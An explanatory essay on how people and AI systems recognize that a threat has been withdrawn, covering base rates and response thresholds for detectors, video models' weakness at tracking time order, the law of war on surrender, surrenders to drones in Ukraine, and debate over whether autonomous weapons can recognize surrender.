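# Recognizing When an Apparent Threat Is No Longer, or Never Was, a Threat

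## What it means for a threat to be withdrawn

A threat is withdrawn when a person who was dangerous, or seemed to be, no longer is. Soldiers, police officers and guards have always had to recognize this change, and now AI systems must too. Some cameras scan for guns, some weapons select their own targets, and some software screens messages and requests for signs of violence. These systems react to threat cues, which are observable features that usually accompany danger, such as the shape of a weapon, a lunge or a violent word. Whether there is any danger also depends on context, meaning all other relevant facts, including what happened before, who is present, what people said and what local custom allows.

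A man stands at a shop counter with a pistol pointed at the clerk. A police officer comes in and shouts at him to drop it. He turns the muzzle away, bends his knees and lowers the pistol toward the floor, his other hand open above his head. A camera over the door has had the pistol in view throughout, and a program that looks for gun shapes gives the last frame the same score as the first. Yet the officer now has good reason to stand down, which means cancelling or reducing a response that has already begun, because the danger has passed or was never there. If the man and the clerk had been actors rehearsing a film, the same pistol would have posed no danger from the start.

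### Capacity, intention and conduct

A threat cue can lead an observer to three separate conclusions: that a person can do harm (capacity), that they mean to (intention), and that they are doing it now (harmful conduct). Police trainers make similar distinctions. The trade magazine American Police Beat (2023) gives the case of a feeble old man in a hospital bed who tells an officer "I'm going to kill you!" His intention is plain, but he probably cannot get out of bed to act on it. New Zealand Police's manual for officers, *TENR-Operational threat assessment*, divides threat into intent, capability, opportunity and physical environment. Opportunity includes whether the suspect is near the intended victim. It belongs under capacity here, because a man with a knife behind a locked door cannot at present stab anyone. Under intent, officers are to ask "Is this a continuing threat?", or in other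 words, whether the threat has been withdrawn.

Capacity, intention and conduct go together often enough for cues to be useful. They come apart in several familiar ways.

- **Surrender.** The person may still have a loaded rifle within reach, so the capacity remains, but has given up the intention to use it.
- **Incapacity.** A badly wounded fighter may hate the enemy as much as ever and be unable to lift a weapon.
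- **Coercion.** Captors force a hostage to drive a car full of explosives at a checkpoint. The hostage has no wish to harm anyone, and the people at the checkpoint are in danger all the same.
- **Ritual.** In a sword dance or a rifle salute, people make the movements of attack with real weapons, under rules that everyone present knows.
- **Play.** Wrestlers, children with toy guns and friends who swear to kill each other in a video game all produce threat cues, and none of them is attacking.

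The hostage is a difficult case because someone can be innocent and still pose a danger. If a system correctly determined that the driver of a car bomb was unwilling, it would still have to deal with the bomb. A gun detector provides evidence about a person's capacity to do harm, a little about their conduct, and almost none about their intention.

### False alarms, misses and base rates

A system that sorts people, acts or texts into dangerous and harmless can raise a false alarm, by treating something harmless as dangerous, or make a miss, by treating something dangerous as harmless. Which error is more common depends partly on the threshold, the estimated probability of danger above which the system triggers a given response. Lowering the threshold leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

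The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, which is how common real danger is among everything the system observes. Suppose a network of cameras records 5,000,000 sightings a year of a person holding something, and in 5 of them the object is a real gun. If the software detects 95 percent of real guns and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sightings, it will produce about 50 false alarms and about 5 true ones (4.75 on average) a year, so roughly 9 percent of its alarms will be real.

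The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of real dangers detected and q for the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Then:

share of alarms that are real = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is one in a million, s is 0.95 and q is 0.00001. Better detection hardly helps, since software that caught every gun would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7 percent to 9.1. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 49 percent. Context could make that cut if a guard who glances at the footage can dismiss nine in ten false alarms without dismissing any real gun.

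Security researchers have known of the trap since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for intrusion detection, the search for attacks on computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put the false alarm rates of most machine-learning detectors at around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the camera network would raise some 5,000 false alarms a year for the same five guns. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to flags for "high-risk" violent offenders. A score can rank people well and still produce mostly false alarms. The paper criticizes the major validation studies of pretrial risk assessments for typically reporting how well a score ranks people and rarely reporting how many flags are correct at the threshold actually used.

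*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags anyone who matches at least a set number of suspicious attributes. As that number rises, flags on innocent people fall very quickly. Past a certain point, though, the system begins to miss real targets, and the share of correct flags improves more slowly or levels off.

### A threshold for each response

A system whose alarms are 91 percent false may still be worth having, depending on what people do when it goes off. Let p be the probability of danger in a particular case, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and holding back has an expected cost of p × C(miss). Responding is the cheaper choice when:

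p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version for machine learning. *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (Sheng and Ling) gives a simplified form, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold for acting is a 1 percent chance of danger, so it can be right to act on a danger that is probably not there. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

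*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives a more extreme example from biology, in which an animal hears a noise that may be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and a lion attack would take 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 percent. Nesse gets this threshold by dividing the first number by the second. The animal uses the 100 calories whether or not the lion is real, so this agrees with the rule that uses C(miss) as long as C(miss) counts only the extra loss from staying put, here 9,900 calories. At the threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are false alarms, and running is still sensible. The animal bears the loss from its own false alarms, but when a guard or a weapon responds to one, the harmless person suffers most of the loss.

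That loss varies greatly with the response, so a single threshold for "danger" makes little sense. The table below uses invented losses, with the loss from a miss fixed at 1,000 units.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | 1 | 0.1% |
| Ask | 5 | 0.5% |
| Warn | 20 | 2% |
| Detain | 250 | 20% |
| Shoot | 9,000 | 90% |

On these numbers, the camera alarm, at about 9 percent, justifies a second look, a question and a warning, but falls far short of justifying a shot. The table simplifies by comparing each response only with doing nothing, and by assuming that a question is as likely as a bullet to stop a gunman. A fuller analysis would compare all the responses at once and choose the one with the lowest expected harm. Whatever the result, the law forbids shooting an enemy who has surrendered.

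Doctors reason in much the same way. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* that a clinician may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. They had groups of postgraduate health students list the harms of each mistake and divide 100 points among them. The share given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold. On when to switch a patient to second-line HIV treatment, one group arrived at 24 percent and another at 46 percent, or 42 after weighing the harms again, although the students were on similar courses and considered the same scenario. Whoever sets the threshold for a camera or a weapon has to make a similar judgment, and there is no reason to expect agreement to be easier.

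Looking again is a separate option because it provides information. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how the physicians Pauker and Kassirer split the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold and treats at once above the upper one. In between, a test is worth more than treating or doing nothing. An officer similarly has to decide whether to act "now, later or not at all", as New Zealand Police put it, and the answer depends on what could happen during the wait. An alarm is evidence, but it doesn't settle the decision. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* works through the expected costs and concludes that the best response to an alarm is sometimes to ignore it.

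All of this assumes that p is roughly right, and often it is not. Elkan notes that one common kind of classifier gives probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. Sheng and Ling tried the formula on twelve datasets, and a threshold tuned on past cases clearly did better on nine.

### Why withdrawal is a problem of time

An estimate of danger holds only for the moment it is made. Suppose the officer in the shop at first puts the chance that the man will fire at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, and that people who have given up lower the gun and raise a hand 100 times as often as people who are about to shoot. If the man does this, the odds fall to 9 to 100, or about 8 percent. The figure of 100 is invented, and it would be lower if people often faked surrender. The officer has to keep watching to make this revision. Under police doctrine, New Zealand's officers must continuously reassess their response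 as a situation unfolds. In Britain, commanders following the College of Policing's *armed deployment* guidance track the level and nature of a threat along a timeline, where time allows, until they no longer realistically expect to need armed officers.

Software can miss that a threat has been withdrawn if it ignores context. A video of a man laying a pistol on the floor, played backward, shows him picking it up. Both versions contain the same frames in a different order, so a system that scores each frame separately cannot tell them apart. A filter that scores single sentences has the same problem with "I'm going to kill you" when the next line is "in the rematch, I mean".

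Researchers have tested this blindness by asking models whether a clip is running forward or backward. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, found that the best general-purpose model was right 61.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.2 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o labeled 87 percent of the clips as forward, though only half were. Sethuraman T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, gave twelve models a wider set of tests. One model described a candle melting when the reversed clip showed it growing back. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.3 percent of anomalies such as an inserted object, but only 30.6 percent of anomalies in time, such as shuffled frames. Humans caught 97 percent of the anomalies in time. In some cases the model had information about the order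 of events, but learned expectations overrode it. Such a model might well report a shooting when a man with a drawn gun puts it down, though the clips showed everyday scenes and neither study tested this with guns.

These were models from 2025 or earlier, and the weakness is not inherent in the technology. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined the encoder, the part of such systems that turns video into numbers. Encoders that handle frames one by one did no better than chance. Most of those that model change across frames scored between 81 and 89 percent, but information about order could still be lost before it reached the language model that gives the answer. A system the researchers built to preserve order at both stages, and trained on the task, scored 98.1 percent, better than people. Whether a system preserves order is a design choice, so a buyer can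 ask about it.

A system may also track events correctly but never withdraw its alarm, sometimes by design. The OPC Foundation's *3.1.13 LatchingAlarm*, an entry in an industrial standard, defines a latching alarm as one that stays on after conditions have returned to normal, until an operator resets it. This makes sense in a factory, because a boiler that overheated for a minute needs an inspection even if it has since cooled. Applied to people, the same rule means that a man who has put down his gun remains "armed" on every screen until somebody clears the entry, and officers on their way to the scene may know nothing else about him. Resetting the alarm whenever the cue disappears would be no better, because a gunman who slips his pistol into his coat is still armed.

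### The main views

There is wide disagreement about how a machine should respond to signs that there is no threat. One view, which draws on the law of war, is that a system must spare a person when there is a clear sign of surrender or helplessness. Others would keep machines out of any decision to use force, because they doubt that machines can read such signs reliably or think machines should not make that choice at all. The advice from policing is to slow down and use time, distance, cover and talk, so that fewer decisions have to be made in a second or two. People who protect schools and public places often prefer to raise the alarm first and let a human check it, because people can die if a gun is missed. In content moderation and chat assistants, where the cue is usually a word, the leading argument is for judging that word in context.

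## The duty to spare people who have stopped fighting

The view based on the law of war is the oldest and strictest of these. Once someone has clearly left a fight, their enemies may not attack them, whatever they were doing a minute before. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight".

In most other respects, the law of war gives soldiers far more freedom to kill than a police officer has. They may attack enemy soldiers who are threatening nobody at the time, even ones who are running away, because the law presumes that every member of a fighting force is dangerous. That presumption no longer applies to someone who has surrendered, been captured or become incapacitated. A soldier who faces a man with raised hands must therefore decide whether the man has met one of these conditions, whereas the officer in the shop estimates how likely the man is to fire. If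 the man has met one, attacking him is unlawful whatever the consequences of sparing him.

### Where the rule comes from

Buchan (2018) recounts in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that the rule developed slowly. The Greek code of honor did not protect soldiers who surrendered, and Roman commanders could accept a surrender or kill the people who offered it. Medieval knights had to accept surrender from one another, but not from common soldiers, non-Christians, or the defenders of a city that had refused to yield before the knights stormed it. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, was the first attempt to set down the laws of war systematically. It forbade soldiers to refuse quarter, which means to refuse to spare an enemy who gives up. By about 1900 most legal writers accepted that custom bound states to the same rule, and the Hague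 Conventions of 1899 and 1907 made it treaty law.

The Hague rules forbid killing or wounding an enemy who has surrendered, and they separately forbid declaring that no quarter will be given. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, keeps both bans. Its Article 40 forbids a commander to order that there be no survivors, to threaten the enemy with such an order, or to fight on that basis. A commander can break this rule before any enemy has tried to surrender. Article 41 protects individuals who have signaled surrender.

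Buchan gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that killing someone who has left the fight serves no military need, because that person no longer threatens anyone. The second is that it is an affront to human dignity. An Israeli military manual makes a similar moral point: a soldier who takes part in a war knowingly risks his life, but the justification for killing him ends when he asks to leave the fight or can no longer take part. The rule also has a practical purpose, because soldiers who expect to die if they surrender have every reason to fight to the end, and more people die on both sides as a result.

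### Article 41, clause by clause

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone the attacker recognizes as hors de combat "or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. It then lists three ways to qualify, all subject to a proviso. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeats the three almost word for word in its guide for the general reader.

The first group consists of people "in the power of an adverse Party". A man in handcuffs clearly qualifies. Buchan argues that the phrase also covers someone who has not been physically seized but is completely at the enemy's mercy. An unarmed soldier at the bottom of a pit with a platoon standing around the edge might be an example. On this reading, the platoon may not shoot him, though it has no duty to invite him to surrender.

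Article 41 requires captors who have no means of holding their prisoners to release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, imagine a platoon that has sent sixty prisoners to a building 500 meters away with four guards. Fighting breaks out, and the commander calls the guards back and tells them to make sure that the prisoners pose no threat. The guards must return to their posts and leave the prisoners unharmed, even though the prisoners may well rejoin their own side. The argument from military need doesn't support sparing the prisoners here, since letting sixty enemy soldiers go free plainly helps the enemy. The remaining reasons to spare them are humanity and the interest that all soldiers have in being able to surrender safely.

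The second group is anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". No treaty lists the accepted signs. According to the official commentary on the Protocol, a soldier on land normally lays down his weapons and raises his hands, but one taken by surprise can surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. A camera can therefore show a weapon on a man whom the law already protects. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a tank commander might turn the main gun away and have the crew climb out. Aircrews have no agreed signal, though they could announce their surrender by radio, jettison their weapons and lower the landing gear.

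The third group is people who cannot defend themselves because wounds or sickness have left them unconscious or otherwise incapacitated. They do not have to signal anything to be protected. A wound alone is not enough, because a soldier with a bullet in the leg can still fire a rifle. Article 42 also protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Nobody may attack them on the way down, and once they land in enemy territory they must have a chance to surrender, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Paratroopers, who jump to fight, do not have this protection.

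All three kinds of protection last only as long as the person "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". The commentary's examples of hostile acts include taking up combat again, trying to contact one's own side, and destroying equipment. Buchan interprets the term broadly. He thinks a prisoner who refuses a reasonable order to kneel, stand still or put his hands behind his back has committed a hostile act and becomes a lawful target. Jasutis and colleagues repeat this in an annex but are more cautious when discussing two prisoners who resist while being tied up. One pulls out a hidden weapon and uses another soldier as a shield, while the other only struggles. The captors must not "attack" either of them, but they may use all reasonable and necessary means of restraint, which can include deadly force against an imminent deadly threat. This more cautious approach seems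 better, since a man who does not kneel may be deaf, badly hurt or unable to understand the order.

A person can also regain protection. The commentary allows countermeasures against someone who commits a hostile act only until he is recognizable again as hors de combat. A soldier might surrender, pick up a grenade, drop it and surrender again within half a minute, and his legal status would change each time.

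Someone who surrenders does not gain the full rights of a prisoner of war until the enemy has him in its power. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, in a passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, explains that the ban on attacking people who surrender protects him until then. During that time he may be standing in the open within range of both armies.

The ICRC's study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, restates the ban as Rule 47. Unlike Article 41, Rule 47 applies to civil wars as well as wars between states and mentions shipwreck. It also refers only to people "who are recognized as hors de combat", leaving out those who should be recognized as such. Taken literally, it would not cover a man whose raised hands the attacker carelessly overlooked. This gap matters for the United States, which has never ratified the Protocol. However,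 customary law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare people they may not target, and Buchan includes people hors de combat in that group.

### Three questions about a surrender

Buchan found that treaties and military manuals rarely specify what makes a surrender legally effective, so he proposed a test with three stages:

1. Has the person done something that clearly shows they no longer intend to take part in the fighting?
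2. Is it reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect the other side to notice?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the other side's authority?

Soldiers who retreat have not surrendered, and they may still be attacked. In 1991, near the border between Kuwait and Iraq, American forces went on attacking Iraqi troops who were clearly retreating, and critics objected. The Department of Defense replied that a retreating force remains dangerous. It gave the example of the march out of the Chosin Reservoir in North Korea in 1950, when American and British troops, outnumbered four to one, turned on the two Chinese armies that were trying to annihilate them and defeated both. The ICRC accepts that soldiers may fire on a retreating enemy. A man who throws away his rifle so that he can run faster has not surrendered either, so he is still a lawful target even though a gun detector would find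 no weapon on him.

White flags are harder to judge, because states disagree about what they mean. The manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and France treat the flag as a sign of surrender, as does the ICRC in its legal glossary. American, Canadian and Ivorian manuals treat it mainly as a request to talk. The British manual gives that meaning first, but adds that in practice the flag has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or a small party display it during a fight.

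British soldiers faced this uncertainty at Goose Green in 1982, during the Falklands War. Some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant went forward with two men to accept what they took to be a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. Apparently one group of Argentines wanted to surrender and another did not, and the second group may never have seen the flag. Buchan concludes that the white flag is not a legally recognized sign of surrender. State practice is divided and does not require so strong a conclusion, which is also poor guidance for a soldier who sees three men waving a white shirt. Jasutis and colleagues say, more usefully, that the side showing the flag must stop firing, the other side should then do the same, and a surrender can follow with weapons on the ground and hands in the air. Each soldier's surrender counts only for that soldier, so fighting may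 continue against those who have not surrendered, and those who have could be caught in the crossfire.

Suppose a wounded soldier is lying a meter from his rifle. If he is unconscious, he is protected without having to pass Buchan's test, which applies only to surrender. If he is awake and could reach the rifle, the enemy may attack him despite his wound until he clearly signals surrender, for example by holding up an empty hand. Buchan would then expect him to follow orders. If he is ordered to push the rifle away but cannot move his arms, his failure to do so should not count as a refusal. If he can move an arm and reaches toward the rifle without being ordered to, the enemy may reasonably take this as a return to the fight. A soldier fifty meters away could easily confuse these situations.

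The second stage excuses an attacker who could not reasonably have known that an enemy was surrendering. During the 1991 war, American tanks fitted with plow blades broke through Iraqi lines and filled in the trenches, burying Iraqi soldiers who had tried to surrender. In its report to Congress, the Department of Defense argued that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that nobody will see his surrender in time or be able to halt the assault. Buchan accepts that it may be unreasonable to expect a soldier attacking at speed and at night to notice a surrender. He expects more of a commander who has an enemy pinned down at a distance in bad weather. If night-vision goggles or powerful binoculars are available, the commander may have to use them before attacking, provided that this does not compromise the military objective. An attacker with better sensors therefore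 has less excuse for failing to notice a surrender.

Unconditional submission, the third stage, is a continuing requirement. During the Falklands War, the head of Britain's army legal service held that British troops still under fire could stay in position and order surrendering soldiers to come to them. A soldier who refused would lose protection, unless the order would have sent him into crossfire. Jasutis and colleagues consider a more ambiguous case, in which forty men put down their weapons and start walking toward a trench, and at fifty meters twenty of them begin to run. The runners may be attacking or fleeing their own side's guns. In Jasutis and colleagues' view, the defenders may fire on them if the context suggests a trick, and it matters whether anyone had told them to walk slowly. The other twenty keep their protection if they clearly still mean to surrender. The runners could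 realistically be fleeing their own side. In Ukraine, Russian commanders allegedly opened fire on one of their own soldiers as he tried to surrender, Khomenko reports in *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter*.

### Who bears the burden

Under a widely accepted principle, people who want to surrender must make this clear. In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights applied this principle to a shooting during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader, was facing a group of officers with submachine guns. One of his companions had told them that the insurgents were unarmed, but a policeman said that Kaszás had a gun. The companion asked Kaszás to give it up, a heated argument followed, and Kaszás drew a pistol from his coat. The officers were ordered to fire, and they shot him. The court found that he had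 not clearly signaled surrender, which would have required him at least to raise his hands. He may have been taking out the pistol to hand it over, and the court accepted that his intentions were unknown, but he bore the risk of that ambiguity.

Sources disagree about what an attacker must do when an enemy tries to surrender. Under the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, a surrender must be genuine, unambiguous, and feasible for the other side to accept. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), written by two American military lawyers, adds that soldiers need not presume a surrender that has not been clearly expressed. Jasutis and colleagues reject the feasibility condition. Article 41 does not contain it, and they consider even the word "offer" misleading because it suggests that the enemy is free to decline. In their view, a person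 is protected from the moment they clearly express an intention to surrender.

In the American manual's example, the members of an antiaircraft gun crew fire at one plane, then raise their hands seconds before a second plane attacks. The manual treats their surrender as ineffective because the second plane's crew cannot land and take them prisoner. Small changes to the example show where the two positions differ.

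| Situation | US manual | Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot could not have seen the raised hands in time | May attack | May attack |
| The pilot sees them, but nobody can take the men into custody | May attack | May not attack |
| Infantry see them and could take custody, but guarding prisoners would be a burden | May not attack | May not attack |

In the first case, both the words "should be recognized" in Article 41 and the American condition excuse the pilot. In the third, the manual also forbids soldiers to refuse a surrender because prisoners would be inconvenient or impractical to guard. The two rules differ only in the second case. Article 41 is more persuasive there because it already excuses attackers who could not have known, and an attacker who does know has little need for a further excuse. The best argument for the American position is that men whom nobody can detain may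 pick up their weapons again as soon as the plane has gone. But the Protocol requires armies to release prisoners they cannot evacuate, which shows that its drafters accepted this kind of risk.

Neither side of this dispute says attackers must invite a surrender before they open fire, except when the targets have parachuted from an aircraft in distress. Human rights law, which governs policing, is stricter and allows force only when it is necessary and proportionate, which usually means giving people a chance to surrender first. In 1982 the UN Human Rights Committee found against Colombia in a case where police had killed people, apparently without warning them or giving them a chance to surrender. Courts disagree about which body of law applies when a government fights rebels in territory it controls.

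### Surrendering to a machine

Surrender traditionally ends with one soldier taking another into custody. An aircraft cannot do that, but Iraqi soldiers surrendered to one during the 1991 Gulf War. An American Pioneer drone was checking the damage from a naval bombardment of Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. Jasutis and colleagues report that as the drone passed low overhead, several soldiers signaled to it that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops later landed on the island and took them prisoner.

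In 2007, two insurgents in Iraq tried to surrender to the crew of an Apache helicopter that had attacked their truck. The crew radioed this to headquarters, and a military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to aircraft and were still valid targets. The crew opened fire again and eventually killed them both. The exchange became public in 2010, when WikiLeaks released the American military's logs. The case fits the second row of the table, since the crew had recognized the surrender and only custody was in doubt. The international relations scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong". In his view, people on the ground can surrender to aircraft but have to do so clearly. Some experts still hold that such a surrender is never valid until ground troops arrive. According to Articles of War, the predominant view is that its validity depends on the circumstances.

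Ukraine has turned surrender to a drone into a routine. Its "I Want to Live" program, which began in 2022, works as follows:

1. A Russian soldier contacts the program by telephone, chatbot or the messaging service Telegram.
2. Staff record his details and give him instructions and coordinates for a meeting place.
3. He goes there and waits for a small drone.
4. When it arrives, he keeps it in sight and raises both hands.
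5. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood.
6. The drone flies off slowly in an obvious direction, and the soldier follows it until he meets Ukrainian troops. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another.

The procedure removes most of the ambiguity that troubles other surrenders. Both sides know the signal in advance, the soldier receives an acknowledgment, and each further step he takes confirms his intention. A piece in Articles of War compares the drone's operator to a lone infantryman who goes out to meet a group of Russians and leads them back. It argues that the surrender is complete once the soldier follows the drone's directions, even if the drone is unarmed, since soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. From then on Ukraine would owe him the care due to a prisoner of war, which could be difficult to provide through a quadcopter. Its forces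 would also need to tell other units along the route that he has surrendered, because a second drone team might otherwise mistake him for an attacker.

It is less clear how many people have used the procedure. By early 2023 the Ukrainian authorities had counted 1.2 million inquiries and more than 4,000 requests to surrender, but the defense ministry had confirmed only one completed surrender through the program, in a video. Khomenko reports that the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, later said more than 100 Russians had surrendered to drone units in the winter of 2026, though that figure was not limited to the program. In these cases, too, operators watched the soldiers by video and escorted them to Ukrainian positions.

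Ground robots have since taken prisoners as well, and some reports describe the machines as autonomous. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62, a ground vehicle armed with a machine gun. In the manufacturer's video, they approach it one at a time, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls this the first documented capture by an autonomous ground combat robot, but also mentions an operator and "remote supervision". It lists automatic functions for detecting, locking onto and tracking targets, which help aim a gun, but none for recognizing surrender. Khomenko describes the vehicle as "operated by" the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade. Most likely, a soldier controlled the robot remotely and decided from the robot's video that the three men had surrendered.

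RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) supports that reading. Most military ground robots still depend on a human operator using radio or a fiber-optic cable. Any autonomy is mostly for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that have already been identified. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link and shrapnel can cut the cable, so armies have a strong incentive to hand more of the work to software.

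The most ambitious claim, and the hardest to check, is President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's announcement in April 2026 that ground robots and drones had taken an enemy position without any infantry and that its occupants had surrendered. He did not identify the operation, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it was an assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025, in which the Khartiya brigade used about 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground vehicles. The Wall Street Journal, which watched footage of that assault, did not report any surrender, and a brigade spokesperson said the soldiers who went in afterward to secure the position found Russian corpses. If Zelenskyy meant a different operation, his announcement does not establish whether a person or a program accepted the surrender.

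## Can an autonomous weapon recognize surrender?

When Russian soldiers surrender to a Ukrainian drone, an operator sees their raised hands on a screen. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets on its own, so either its software has to recognize the surrender, or commanders have to use it only where nobody is likely to surrender. Some philosophers, lawyers and humanitarian organizations doubt that software can recognize surrender well enough, and many of them want to keep such weapons away from people altogether. Others reply that soldiers are bad at it too, and that the law requires less than the critics suppose.

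### Surrender as a message

*Twenty seconds to comply*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), was the first full-length ethical treatment of the problem. Sparrow assumed that machines could already pick out military targets in some settings, and asked whether that would be enough. A weapon might, for example, identify enemy soldiers by detecting a human-sized heat source within half a meter of a radar echo typical of a firearm. A man who has just laid his rifle at his feet would still fit that description. To spare him, the weapon would also have to recognize that he is surrendering.

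The signs of surrender also vary with the setting. Tank crews climb out of their vehicles, whereas a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Two armies may interpret the same gesture differently. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who overlooked it would be negligent. Expressing surrender, like making a promise, changes people's obligations, in this case by turning a lawful target into an unlawful one. People are very good at reading one another's purposes, but Sparrow expected machines to struggle with this for perhaps several decades.

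A weapon that always accepted raised hands as surrender would also be easy to fool. Even when a surrender is sincere, a machine that cannot take prisoners has to leave the soldiers where they are, and if no troops come to collect them, Sparrow thinks they may rejoin the war after a reasonable time. Armies that expected this might start to treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. Ukraine's procedure avoids the problem by having the surrendering soldier follow the drone to people who can take him into custody.

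### How reliable is reliable enough?

Sparrow describes three standards that a weapon might have to meet.

- **The empirical standard.** The weapon recognizes surrender as often as soldiers actually do in the field, including soldiers who are careless or do not bother to look.
- **The reasonable expectation standard.** It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered.
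- **Perfection.** It is right nearly 100 percent of the time.

Suppose that 100 soldiers clearly surrender, and that ordinary troops would recognize 80 of the surrenders and conscientious troops 95. These figures are invented, and Sparrow offers no real ones. A weapon that recognized 90 would spare ten more people than ordinary troops would, but it would still fall short of what we expect from a soldier who does his duty.

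Sparrow reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the empirical standard, although Arkin was writing about attacking only combatants, not about surrender in particular. Once machines do better than soldiers, replacing soldiers with them saves lives, which anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should welcome. Those who think a surrendering soldier has a personal claim on his attacker will want at least the reasonable expectation standard, because sending a robot does not reduce what the attacker owes him. The argument for near perfection is that we forgive soldiers' mistakes partly because human senses and attention are limited, and it is not obvious that machines share those limits. Sparrow does not choose among the three standards, but in 2015 he thought machines might not meet even the lowest for some time.

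### Ways around the problem

An army could require a person to approve the weapon's fire instead of relying on software to recognize surrender. Sparrow objects that if approval is required only in doubtful cases, nobody will check the cases where the software has wrongly ruled out surrender. If approval is always required, the weapon is useless when the enemy jams its radio or events move too fast for a person to judge, which are the situations where armies most want autonomy. A weapon that always needs approval is also not autonomous by the usual definition.

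Designers could instead limit what the weapon may attack. John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate, suggested that machines might attack only other machines, only troops who are firing, or only the enemy's weapons. He imagined diamond-tipped saws that would destroy a soldier's rifle and leave the soldier unharmed. Troops who are firing have plainly not surrendered, but they would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near, as they are entitled to do. The weapon could not then attack them while they moved or lay in wait. Attacks on a tank's gun can kill the crew, and supposedly nonlethal weapons such as rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill too.

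Another possibility is a surrender beacon, an electronic device that sends an internationally agreed signal. Sparrow finds this plausible for aircraft, ships and armored vehicles, less so for every infantryman in the world, and wildly implausible for militias. Beacons solve the problem only if they become the sole way to surrender to a machine, since otherwise the weapon still has to recognize raised hands. But then a soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, could not surrender to the weapon. Sparrow leaves open whether that would be acceptable. No army can guarantee that every attempt at surrender will succeed, but deploying a weapon that will attack people who are obviously giving up is a different matter.

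Sparrow thinks the most promising course is to confine autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognize. The American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine that launched a torpedo, was designed to attack only submerged submarines, so it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered. Ships use flags and lights that machines could already read fairly well in 2015. He also includes combat between aircraft because, he argues, they have no widely agreed way to surrender, although the official commentary on the 1977 Protocol describes waggling the wings with the cockpit open as a signal of surrender. This approach rules out many of the uses armies have in mind, above all fighting infantry in cities and jungles.

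### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow argues that if an army uses a weapon that cannot reliably recognize surrender, much depends on how long the weapon operates between launch and impact. He describes a weapon as being on a *tight leash* when that time is short and the person who launches it can see the few possible targets, and so can check whether anyone is surrendering. A torpedo may run for as long as 40 minutes, and a ship might surrender in that time. Hitting it would then be a tragedy but not a war crime, so long as the ship was a lawful target and had given no sign of surrender when the torpedo was launched.

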